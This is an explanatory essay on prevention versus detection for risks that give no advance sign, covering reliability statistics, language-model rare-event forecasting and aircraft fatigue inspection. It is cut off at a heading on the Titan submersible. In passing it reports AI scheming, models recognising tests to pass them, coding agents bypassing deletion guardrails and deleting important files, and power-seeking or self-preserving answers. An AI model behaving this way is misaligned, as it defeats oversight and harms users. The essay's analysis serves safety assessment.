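# Prevention versus detection for risks that cannot be observed in advance

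## Prevention, detection and the reasons a risk may give no advance sign

Prevention lowers the chance or size of a harm through how people build a thing, or whether they build it at all, and does not require anyone to find the particular fault. Detection means looking for a fault or its early signs so that someone can respond before harm occurs. A household worried about gas leaks in the kitchen can detect them with a gas alarm, or prevent them by cutting off the gas and cooking on an electric hob. The alarm has to pick up the leak, but switching to electric works even if nobody would ever have found the joint that was going to fail.

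Engineers make the same division between prevention and detection in failure mode and effects analysis, where they go through a product's possible failures one by one. Johnson, in *FMECA*, lists controls that prevent a cause or make it rarer, controls that detect the cause, and controls that detect the resulting failure before the product reaches the customer. The two kinds of control also have different roles in the scoring. Accendo Reliability's *Leveraging the Value of Today* explains that engineers use the preventive controls when they rank how often a problem will occur.

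Testing, inspection and monitoring are all forms of detection. A test tries a system out before use, an inspection examines its parts, and a monitor tracks it in service. Any of them can lead to a redesign, but only after someone has found a problem. Recovery measures, such as evacuation plans and spare capacity, are used once harm has begun. They belong to a third category, separate from prevention and detection, called resilience, which is the ability to absorb harm, recover and learn from it, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

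Automatic shut-offs are hard to classify as either prevention or detection. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) counts the safety valve on a steam boiler and the dead man's handle on a train among the practices of safe design. But the valve responds to high pressure and the handle to a slackened grip. Because both need a sign before they act, this section treats them as detection with an automatic response.

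Usage also varies between fields. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories of hazards such as asbestos, uses "prevention" for action against known risks and "precaution" for action against surprises. The argument about unobservable risks depends on the wider sense of "prevention", which covers both.

Official guidance already leans towards prevention. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of international technical standards, ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that the US Congress's audit office issues for federal managers, now tells them to prioritise preventive controls. ISO/IEC's reason is that features built into a product tend to keep working, whereas guards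 fail or people defeat them, and users ignore instructions. This reason applies even to hazards that everyone can see, so it is separate from the argument that some risks cannot be observed in advance.

### Measuring a detector and what it leaves behind

Two probabilities describe how well a detector works. Its sensitivity, *d*, is the probability that it flags a fault when there is one. Its false alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that it flags a fault when there is none. Both are needed to judge a detector, because a gas alarm that sounds all day has a sensitivity of 1 but also a false alarm rate of 1. Warning time is the time between the first readable sign of a fault and the harm, and it must be longer than the response takes.

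Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after a safeguard is in place. Suppose that a fault, if nobody intervenes, has probability *p* of causing a loss *L* in a given year, and that a response to a flag succeeds in time with probability *r*. The residual risk with a detector is then

*pL*(1 − *dr*).

With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *L* at $10 million, the expected loss without any safeguard is $10,000 a year. A detector with *d* = 0.9 and a response that always succeeds brings it down to $1,000. If *d* is zero, it stays at $10,000 however good the response, and it stays there too if *d* is 1 but every warning comes too late. A design change that cuts *p* to 1 in 10,000 also brings the expected loss to $1,000, and *d* does not enter into it. (The sum leaves out what the design change and the false alarms cost, which may well settle the matter.)

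### Six reasons a risk may be unobservable in advance

A hidden fault is one that the detectors in use are unlikely to flag. A different detector may flag it easily, so the reason *d* is low matters.

A risk may give no advance sign because it is too rare to show up in tests. A failure that occurs on average once in a million hours has about one chance in a thousand of appearing in a thousand-hour trial. Hansson gives an example from structural engineering, where there are often too few data on a material's strength to tell which of two standard probability curves fits. The curves give nearly the same probabilities for ordinary samples but can differ enormously for the very weak ones, which are the ones that break. More data, from longer trials or more units in service, would help here.

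The first Ariane 5 rocket, which the European Space Agency lost in June 1996, had a fault that appeared only in conditions that the tests did not reproduce, so more data of the same sort would not have saved it. Its guidance unit came from its predecessor, Ariane 4, and Furniss reported at the time that nobody had tested the unit for the new launch environment. The unit stopped supplying guidance data 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*, adequate testing of the unit could have revealed the fault, so it stayed hidden only because of which tests the programme chose to run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* describes the same gap in AI, where benchmarks sample particular tasks and a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components that it will work with in use.

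Widening the range of test conditions stops working when something conceals the fault. The standard worry in AI is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a system recognises every test, it can pass any number of them. Observers then need evidence the system does not control, or they need to look where it does not expect to be observed. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) takes the second approach by searching for incidents in real-world use. Its examples include coding agents that bypassed guardrails against deleting files and deleted important ones. Such incidents come to light after some harm, and observers presumably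 find the clumsier concealment first.

Other hazards are in plain view, but their effects are delayed. Doctors gave patients the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilboestrol, and the damage appeared in their children. To detect this kind of harm, an observer must either wait or find an early marker that tracks it. The European Environment Agency found that benzene and asbestos had quick, obvious effects before the slow ones, sometimes by decades, but that the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer did not.

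CFCs are also the usual example of a hazard that nobody had conceived of. They were inert, and less dangerous by ordinary standards than the chemicals they replaced. Until a 1974 hypothesis described how they might deplete ozone in the stratosphere, regulators could not assign a probability to that outcome because they had not thought of it. Decision theorists call this unawareness. Instruments would have been little help, since regulators did not know which readings should alarm them. The ISO/IEC definition of "safe" does not cover such cases, because it refers to protection from recognised hazards.

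Finally, the first sign may be the disaster itself. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved a blocked filter, closed backup valves, an indicator light hidden behind a tag and a stuck relief valve. Large plants have minor problems like these all the time. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that nothing distinguished them beforehand from countless other small faults, and that only their combination was dangerous. Watching each valve more closely would not have revealed that danger, but modelling or rehearsing how the parts interact might have, if somebody had thought to include that combination.

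One hazard can fall under several of these headings. Before 1959, the cancer mesothelioma was both an unsuspected and a delayed effect of asbestos. The headings are still worth separating because more of the same testing helps when an effect is rare, but in very few other cases.

### The argument for prevention

The central argument runs as follows, with "monitor" standing for any kind of detection.

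1. A monitor helps only against hazards that give a readable sign in time.
2. Some grave hazards give no such sign.
3. Monitoring therefore leaves those hazards untouched.
4. Some designs lower risk without any sign.
5. So, for those hazards, effort should go to design.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and premise 3 follows from 1 and 2. But premise 2 is puzzling, because it is not clear what reason anyone could have to believe in a hazard that nobody has observed.

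A particular fault may give no sign even when there is plenty of evidence about faults of its type. Some of this evidence is theoretical, such as the 1974 hypothesis about CFCs, which came before anyone had found the ozone hole. Some of it comes from known classes of hazard. The European Environment Agency points out that CFCs were artificial and new, were known to persist in the environment, and would spread everywhere. These facts did not point to ozone, but they were enough to show that any problem would be worldwide and last for many years.

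Analogy is a third, less reliable source. Baum (2018), in *Resilience to global catastrophe*, looks to the collapses of ancient societies for insight into a possible global collapse, but concedes that no earlier civilisation was nearly as large or interconnected as the present one. Still, complete ignorance of a risk is unusual. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, gives the example of Venice during the Black Death. The Venetians knew that something was spreading the plague and quarantined incoming ships, even though they did not know that a bacterium caused it.

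Premise 2 is believable in general, but it needs an argument in any given case, because it is easy to call a hazard unobservable when nobody has looked. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, was identified in British cattle in 1986. Research into whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. According to the European Environment Agency, the government was meanwhile offering reassurances that cited a lack of evidence, when nobody was looking for that evidence. In many of the agency's other case histories, adequate information also existed well before regulators acted, which supports the case for better detection.

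Premise 4 is one of the two points most open to attack, though it has some support. Engineers build a bridge to bear, say, twice its greatest expected load, and Hansson lists "possibly unknown failure mechanisms" among the things this margin is meant to cover. But a design rests on assumptions, which can fail as silently as any other fault. The *Titanic*'s builders divided the hull into sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People therefore believed the ship was unsinkable, and it sailed with lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Downer argues more generally in *Rational Accidents* that engineering tests and models have inherent limits, so even the most rigorous assessment can contain undetectable errors. If that is right, an engineer who relies on a design, like one who relies on a monitor, cannot be sure of knowing when the safeguard has stopped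 working.

The argument also has a logical gap. Premise 4 is that *some* designs work without a sign, but the conclusion needs designs that work against the hazards that monitoring misses. A thicker beam does nothing about a toxic coating. Removing a substance or machine altogether also removes its unknown faults, but something usually takes its place, as CFCs did, and the replacement has unknown faults of its own. In *Managing Extraordinary Risks*, Helm draws on experience in New Zealand's government to make the related objection that measures to control a specific risk require prior knowledge that the risk exists. This objection is strongest where nobody has conceived of the hazard, and much weaker where people know the hazard well but cannot tell when it will strike.

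The other weak point is the step to 5, which ignores cost. Even if monitoring achieves nothing against a hazard, design may not be worth its price, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Helm argues that mitigating very rare threats is not usually cost-effective, because so many are plausible and each is unlikely. Helm would leave them to response services and general resilience, a third option that the argument omits. But the European Environment Agency observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and come later, so a quick comparison will tend to favour doing nothing.

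How far resilience can substitute for design depends on whether anyone would be able to recover. Baum thinks that no one could recover from some threats. If humanity faced an AI vastly more powerful than itself, it could do little to become more resilient, and lowering the probability of the threat may be more effective.

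## What a record without failures can show

When the only difficulty is that a failure is rare, more testing of the same kind will eventually reveal it, and it is easy to work out how much. Suppose a system has passed all of its *n* trials. Its probability of failure per trial, *p*, may be zero, or it may just be too small for a failure to have turned up yet. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

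(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A thousand trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, failure probabilities above about 3 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6 in 1,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. After 4,602 demands without a failure, an assessor can claim with 99% confidence that the software's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. The paper requires that testers draw the demands with the same frequencies as in real use, and that the "oracle", which decides whether each response was correct, is never wrong.

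*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this system is better than the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely a bad system was before testing.

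A test programme of *n* independent trials has a sensitivity of *d* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ to a fault that causes a failure with probability *p* in each trial. Three thousand trials have a sensitivity of 0.95 to a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 trials, but only 0.003 to one that causes a failure once in a million.

### A target of one failure in a billion hours

Some critical equipment in civil airliners must fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, a single unit would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing to show this.

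Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the target in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, though it may look absurd. A system that only just met it would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a slightly stricter case at NASA, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability of one within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/*μ*), where *μ* is the mean time to failure. For a probability of 10⁻⁹ over 10 hours, *μ* is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait in proportion, so 10,000 copies would produce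 their first failure after 10⁶ hours on average, or about 114 years. This kind of estimate needs at least one failure, and an estimate based on only one would be poor. Butler and Finelli add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, which would take 114,000 years on average to produce a first failure.

Their result depends on how often the system receives input. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so a 10-hour mission contains at least 360,000 chances to fail. If a system received one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish extreme reliability for a system this slow, but few of the systems that control aircraft or reactors in real time receive input so rarely.

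### Why fixing bugs and extrapolating does not help

Developers usually test a program, fix the bugs they find and test again, and the failure rate falls as they go. A "reliability growth model" fits a curve to this improvement and predicts the failure rate after the latest fix, so a team could perhaps use it to establish a rate of 10⁻⁹ without a million years of testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In program A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of debugging. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each repair cutting the probability by a factor of about four. At ten inputs a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over 10 hours requires a failure probability per input of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. If this trend continues, the program reaches that level once the team has removed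 23 bugs.

But the team has to find the bugs before it can remove them. The 23rd bug causes a failure on only about one input in 100 trillion. At a tenth of a second per input, the team would need about 340,000 years on average to find it. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these figures assume that the straight line holds far below the lowest point anyone measured, and checking that assumption would take just as much testing.

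The slowdown happens because testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures early. The remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini report that in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the mean time to failure that the system had reached. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which growth models mostly don't account for. The only way they see to become confident in the latest repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure, so the 3/*n* rule applies again.

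Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to show that a system is very reliable, but only if its parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, and testers need to measure only the one-in-a-million rate. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. A clean record could not establish independence for very reliable versions either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur about once in ten million hours, hundreds of times more often than independence implies. Testers could run that system for 100 years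 and probably see no joint failure.

### Starting from what the assessor already believes

The analysis so far has used only the trial results, but assessors usually know something about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it on the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first take an observer who brings no useful knowledge. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive a further *t* hours is

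*R* = *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀).

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For a 95% chance of survival, the observer can look only about 53 hours ahead. An even chance of surviving the next billion hours takes a billion clean hours first. (With this prior, the probability that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀ comes out at 95%, so the Bayesian and classical answers agree.)

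An observer who starts with a favourable prior can claim more, but nearly all of the extra confidence comes from the prior. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, the observer must essentially believe that figure before the test begins.

One possible source of such a strong belief is the record of the development method. If a method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable systems in *n* attempts, and the observer had no view of it beforehand, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system falls short. This estimate is probably optimistic, since it treats every project as alike and assumes that somebody has confirmed the ten successes. Mathematical proof is another possible source, but a proof applies to a formal description of a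 program and its surroundings, and the description may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini also consider combining several kinds of evidence, and find that this helps but still falls far short of supporting such a strong belief.

Nearly twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held to their basic message in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, although faster and cheaper computers by then allowed very extensive testing on simulated hardware. With enough simulated trials, *n* may no longer be the limiting factor. It then matters more whether the simulator gives the program realistic inputs and whether the oracle detects every wrong answer.

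They also reject the idea, which some readers had drawn from their earlier paper, that reliability can never be demonstrated beyond some fixed number. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the target was modest enough for testing to reach. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand for the station's software-based protection system. A review found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and extensive testing later supported that figure with high confidence. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating 10⁻³ takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. The UK EPR, a later reactor proposed for Britain, had a requirement of 10⁻⁹ for its protection system, which would take three billion.

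If nobody can demonstrate that a system meets a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini think the honest choices are to accept limited confidence, openly set a weaker requirement, or not deploy the system. Some engineers have cited the same arithmetic to justify certifying software on good development practice alone, since nobody can require an impossible demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not guarantee any particular failure rate. Using techniques that avoid, remove or rule out bugs provides evidence for what they call the probability of perfection, which is how strongly one believes that the software has no relevant fault and so will never fail because of one.

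### The worst prior that fits

Even an expert with sound beliefs will struggle to state a whole probability distribution. They may only be able to say "I am 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000." Many different priors fit that statement, and the choice between them can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, requires the expert to state only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. It calculates the result under the most pessimistic prior that fits those beliefs.

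Suppose the expert has a confidence of 1 − *x* that the probability of failure on demand is at most *y*. Before any testing, the worst prior puts all of that confidence exactly at *y* and all of the doubt at 1, a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

*x* + *y* − *xy*.

This is very harsh. With a doubt *x* of 0.01 and a bound *y* of 0.0005, the risk is about 0.0105, almost all of it from the 1% of doubt. To use a figure of 1 in 1,000 in this way, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the true value was below 1 in 10,000.

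A few tests help a great deal, because a system that always fails cannot pass any. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case falls from 0.0105 to 0.000573, close to the expert's original 0.0005. However many more tests the system passes, the figure never drops below 0.0005, because the expert has given no reason to think the system is any better than that.

The floor disappears if the expert gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. Enough tests without a failure then push that probability towards 1. Bishop and colleagues think that experts would find it easier to defend a belief that a system might have no faults than a belief about tiny failure rates. An engineer may have grounds for saying that a simple, formally verified program could be completely right. It is much harder to justify saying that a program too complex to be faultless will fail only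 once in ten million demands.

### When more passes lower confidence

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, which an assessor may doubt. One test may closely resemble the next, or all of them may be unusually easy. The oracle may also miss a certain kind of failure every time. Salako and Zhao included this doubt in conservative Bayesian inference and found that confidence rises as failure-free tests accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero.

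A simplified example shows how this can happen. An assessor wants to know whether a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and starts with three possibilities in mind:

- a 75% chance that the system is good, failing once in 100,000 demands, and that the tests are independent;
- a 20% chance that it is bad, failing slightly more than once in 10,000 demands, and that the tests are independent;
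- a 5% chance that it is equally bad and the tests are completely correlated, so that if it passes one it passes them all.

The middle column below gives the assessor's confidence that the system is good. The right-hand column gives the same confidence if the good system has no faults and everything else stays the same.

| Tests passed without failure | Good system fails once in 100,000 demands | Good system has no faults |
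|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 94% |

Passing the early tests raises confidence because it makes a bad system with independent tests less likely. But a system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests, while a bad system with completely correlated tests has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of passing any number of them. After a million passes, correlation is therefore a much better explanation of the record. This never happens in the right-hand column, because a perfect system is certain to pass.

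Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, prove the general version. If *θ* is the prior probability of perfection, *φ* the prior probability of positive correlation and *b* the required bound, the lowest confidence that fits the assessor's beliefs approaches

*θ*/(*θ* + (1 − *b*)*φ*)

as the tests accumulate. With *θ* = 0.75, *φ* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.0001, this gives the 94% in the table. Further passes cannot raise it, since both remaining explanations predict them almost equally well. The assessor needs some other kind of evidence, for example an independent check of the oracle.

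The falling figure is a worst case, so it does not mean that engineers should trust a system less each time it passes a test. A real assessor who saw a million passes would probably start to believe that the failure rate was well below 1 in 100,000, but the worst-case prior gives such rates no probability, because the assessor claimed no grounds for them. The result does show that even a small doubt about the tests matters a great deal when the record is very long. A system that can recognise a test and behave well while it lasts is an extreme case of the same problem.

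Salako and Zhao find that in some cases a record with a few isolated failures eventually supports more confidence than a record with none. If tests were completely correlated, one failure would mean that every later test failed too, so a success after a failure shows that the correlation is not complete. The recorded failure also shows that the oracle can catch at least one kind.

Salako and Zhao think it is reasonable to believe in the perfection of a nuclear reactor's protection software, which may be simple enough to have no faults. They do not think this is reasonable for self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning to carry out a complex task. They assume that the cars' failure rate is above zero, and under that assumption, doubt about independence does eventually undermine a clean record.

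Recent work has made the method more general without making extreme claims easier to support. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an explicit worst-case solution for assessors who can say how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of several ranges. In one example, the assessor wants a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor whose prior treats every failure probability as equally likely needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who uses that prior only to set the probabilities of three ranges, and assumes nothing more about its shape, needs 46,861. The exact shape of the prior, which few people could defend in detail, therefore accounts for a difference of about 42,000 tests. Salako and Muhammad still describe ultra-high reliability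 as often infeasible to demonstrate.

A pessimistic prior does not guarantee a cautious answer either. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Whether the log distinguishes the two makes no difference to the result as long as the monitor never fails, but it can matter a great deal after a single failure. In one case, an assessor whose log recorded the type of failure needed about 10¹³ further clean decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor whose log did not. With weaker prior knowledge about the two failure types, no number of clean decisions would have been enough. The assessor with the less detailed log reached the more optimistic conclusion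 despite using the most pessimistic prior available. The paper also finds the rise and fall in confidence when the assessor doubts that the monitor's decisions are independent.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Tests of AI language models can also miss rare failures. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), developers typically test models on hundreds to thousands of queries, but models in use answer billions a day. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries could still give them at a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, which is three million a day at a billion queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that safety training often works by making unwanted outputs improbable, so they become too rare for testers to see but may still occur in use.

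Jones and colleagues don't just record whether a model passes or fails each test. They estimate the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A model's answers vary, so a query that produces a harmless answer today may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. A set of test queries may produce no harmful answer even though some of them were much more likely to produce one than others.

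To make a forecast from these near misses, the researchers measure the elicitation probability of every test query and keep the ten highest. They convert each one, *p*, to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line at the top end. Extending the line gives an estimate for the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000 from a test set of only 1,000.

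The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models that Anthropic released in 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error because they falsely reassure developers, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, rather than the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, again with fairly small errors. They caution that these answers may not match what a model does in more open-ended situations.

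These results are much better than the 3/*n* rule could give, and the researchers' line, unlike the one through program A1's bugs, was checked against larger samples. But the check covered only deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken far more computation.

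The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past use will often be a good guide to future use, but they note that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new things to do with it. If either happens, the line may be wrong for real queries even if it is accurate for the test queries. The forecast could also be wrong if the model behaves differently when tested.

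Other researchers estimate rare probabilities more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where running the model and counting would take too long. One approach it describes breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. If a harmful answer lies eight steps away and each step has a probability of one in ten given the one before, the answer's probability is 10⁻⁸, but each probability that has to be measured is one in ten. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers another efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, intended to guide decisions about release.

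*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a search can find a model's worst failures without showing how likely they are in ordinary use. It also reports that OpenAI's simulations of real use, which estimate how common a behaviour is, lose precision when the behaviour is rare enough. All of these methods need somebody to specify the behaviour first, so they can estimate the chance that a model explains how to make chlorine gas, but not the chance of a harm that nobody has thought to look for.

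Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release. Developers would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and use it to estimate how much longer they could run the model at low risk. Because the queries would come from real users, the assumption about matching distributions would be easier to satisfy. A rise in the highest probability could also give developers a warning before the first harmful answer.

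## From sign to response: when monitoring works and when it fails

A warning averts harm only if several things go right. The fault has to give a sign, a sensor has to record it, someone has to read the record correctly, there has to be a response that people will carry out, and the response has to come in time. If any one of these links fails, the harm happens as though nobody had been watching. The chance of averting it is therefore a product:

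P(averted) = P(sign) × P(recorded | sign) × P(read | recorded) × P(response | read) × P(in time | response).

The vertical bar means "given", and each factor is conditional on all the earlier links having held. The product of the first three factors is the sensitivity *d*, and the product of the last two is *r*, the chance that a response to a flag succeeds in time.

If each of five links works 90% of the time, the chance of averting harm is only 59%. Measuring each link separately can also overstate how well it works during a real fault. Suppose control-room staff correctly interpret 90% of all readings, nearly all of which are routine, but only 30% of those caused by a real fault. Using 30% for that link lowers the chance of averting harm to about 20%. A perfect sensor would then raise it only to 22%, whereas training the staff to recognise 90% of real faults would bring it back to 59%.

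### Cracks in aircraft

Monitoring works well against metal fatigue in aircraft. Repeated loads start tiny cracks, which usually grow over thousands of flights before a part breaks. Engineers can measure how fast the cracks grow, inspectors can find them with instruments, and an airline can repair the part or ground the aircraft.

Early rules relied on "safe-life" design rather than inspection, according to the FAA's *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011), a history of the rules by the US aviation regulator. Engineers either kept stresses too low for cracks to start or retired each part before they expected it to crack. This is prevention because nobody has to find a crack, but it depends on knowing how long the part will last.

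The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner, and three of them broke up in flight within a year, starting in May 1953. The manufacturer did not know that the fuselage had a far shorter fatigue life than tests had indicated, as the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains. It had run its fatigue test on a structure that had already been through a strength test. That test's heavy load had stretched the metal at the most stressed points, which made cracks slower to start there than in an aircraft in service.

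In 1956, US rules added "fail-safe" design as an alternative. If one member of a fail-safe structure breaks, the neighbouring members carry the load until someone notices the damage. Manufacturers of most airliners certified in the 1960s and 1970s preferred this approach, which required no full-scale fatigue test and set no limit on an aircraft's life. But Lincoln, who reviewed structural failures in the US Air Force, writes that the 1973 crash of an F-4 fighter showed conclusively that a structure was not fail-safe unless inspectors could find the broken member before the next one failed.

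An accident in May 1977 showed the same thing. Half of the tailplane came off a Dan-Air Boeing 707 cargo flight as it approached Lusaka, Zambia, and all six people aboard died. The FAA's *Boeing 707-300* traces the accident to a crack in the top chord, the upper edge of the tailplane's main rear beam. Investigators estimated that the crack had been growing for about 7,200 flights. The FAA's online copy of the British findings, AIB (2022), adds that neither the airline's scheduled inspections nor the manufacturer's recommended ones could detect a partial crack there, though they would probably have detected a chord that had broken right through. But when engineers later cut the chord on another tailplane, the rest of the beam failed at about the load the aircraft had been under during its approach, so inspectors would have had almost no time to act once the damage was detectable.

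Boeing had tested an earlier 707 tailplane and shown that it was fail-safe, and had assumed the same was true of a larger one with a different beam. After the crash, inspectors found cracks in 38 of the 521 aircraft of this type in service. The FAA ordered inspections with eddy-current instruments, which find cracks by their effect on an electric current, and soon required repeat inspections every 375 flights. In 1979 it made operators add another chord to the beam. The inspections protected the fleet while Boeing worked on a better design.

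The accident also helped bring in a new rule in December 1978 based on "damage tolerance". Engineers now assume that cracks exist, work out how long the structure will stay strong enough as the cracks grow, and schedule inspections often enough to catch them. Engineers still use safe-life design for parts they cannot inspect. TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies* (2018) explains that the manufacturer chooses between the two approaches by asking whether each major component can be inspected.

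Damage tolerance can work even with mediocre inspections. Suppose that a crack is detectable for 9,000 flights before it becomes dangerous, that inspectors look every 3,000 flights, and that each inspection has an 80% chance of finding it. If misses are independent, the probability that the crack escapes all three inspections is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Inspecting twice as often would allow six inspections and reduce this probability to 0.0064%. But if the crack grew three times as fast, the original schedule would allow only one inspection, and 20% of such cracks would escape.

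The misses may well not be independent. If inspectors miss a crack because a fastener hides it or their instrument is wrong for the job, they will probably miss it at the next inspection too. Suppose that the method can never find 5% of cracks because of where they lie, and that it finds the others often enough to keep the average sensitivity at 80%. About 5.4% of cracks then escape three inspections, nearly seven times as many as if the misses were independent. Doubling the number of inspections reduces this only to 5.0%. The Dan-Air crack was one that the method could not find while it was still partial, so inspectors needed a different instrument, not more inspections of the same kind.

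(Some dependence on time helps. Cracks are easier to find as they grow, so the last inspection is usually better than the first.)

The estimate of 9,000 flights can also go out of date. Lincoln describes a failure in the T-38, a training jet, after the US Air Force's training command greatly changed how it used the aircraft. The command didn't tell the maintenance engineers, so they left the inspection intervals unchanged.

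Inspection has limits even in aviation. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost the upper skin along about a third of its fuselage in flight after a joint failed from fatigue. Small cracks at many neighbouring rivet holes can join up while each is still hard to find. The FAA reports that industry and regulators agreed not to rely on inspection against this kind of widespread damage. They made replacing or modifying the structure the main defence, with inspections as a supplement where practical. After three decades of damage tolerance, a 2011 rule also brought back something like a safe life. It requires manufacturers to set a limit, backed by full-scale fatigue tests, on how long an aircraft's maintenance programme remains valid.

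### The *Titan* submersible

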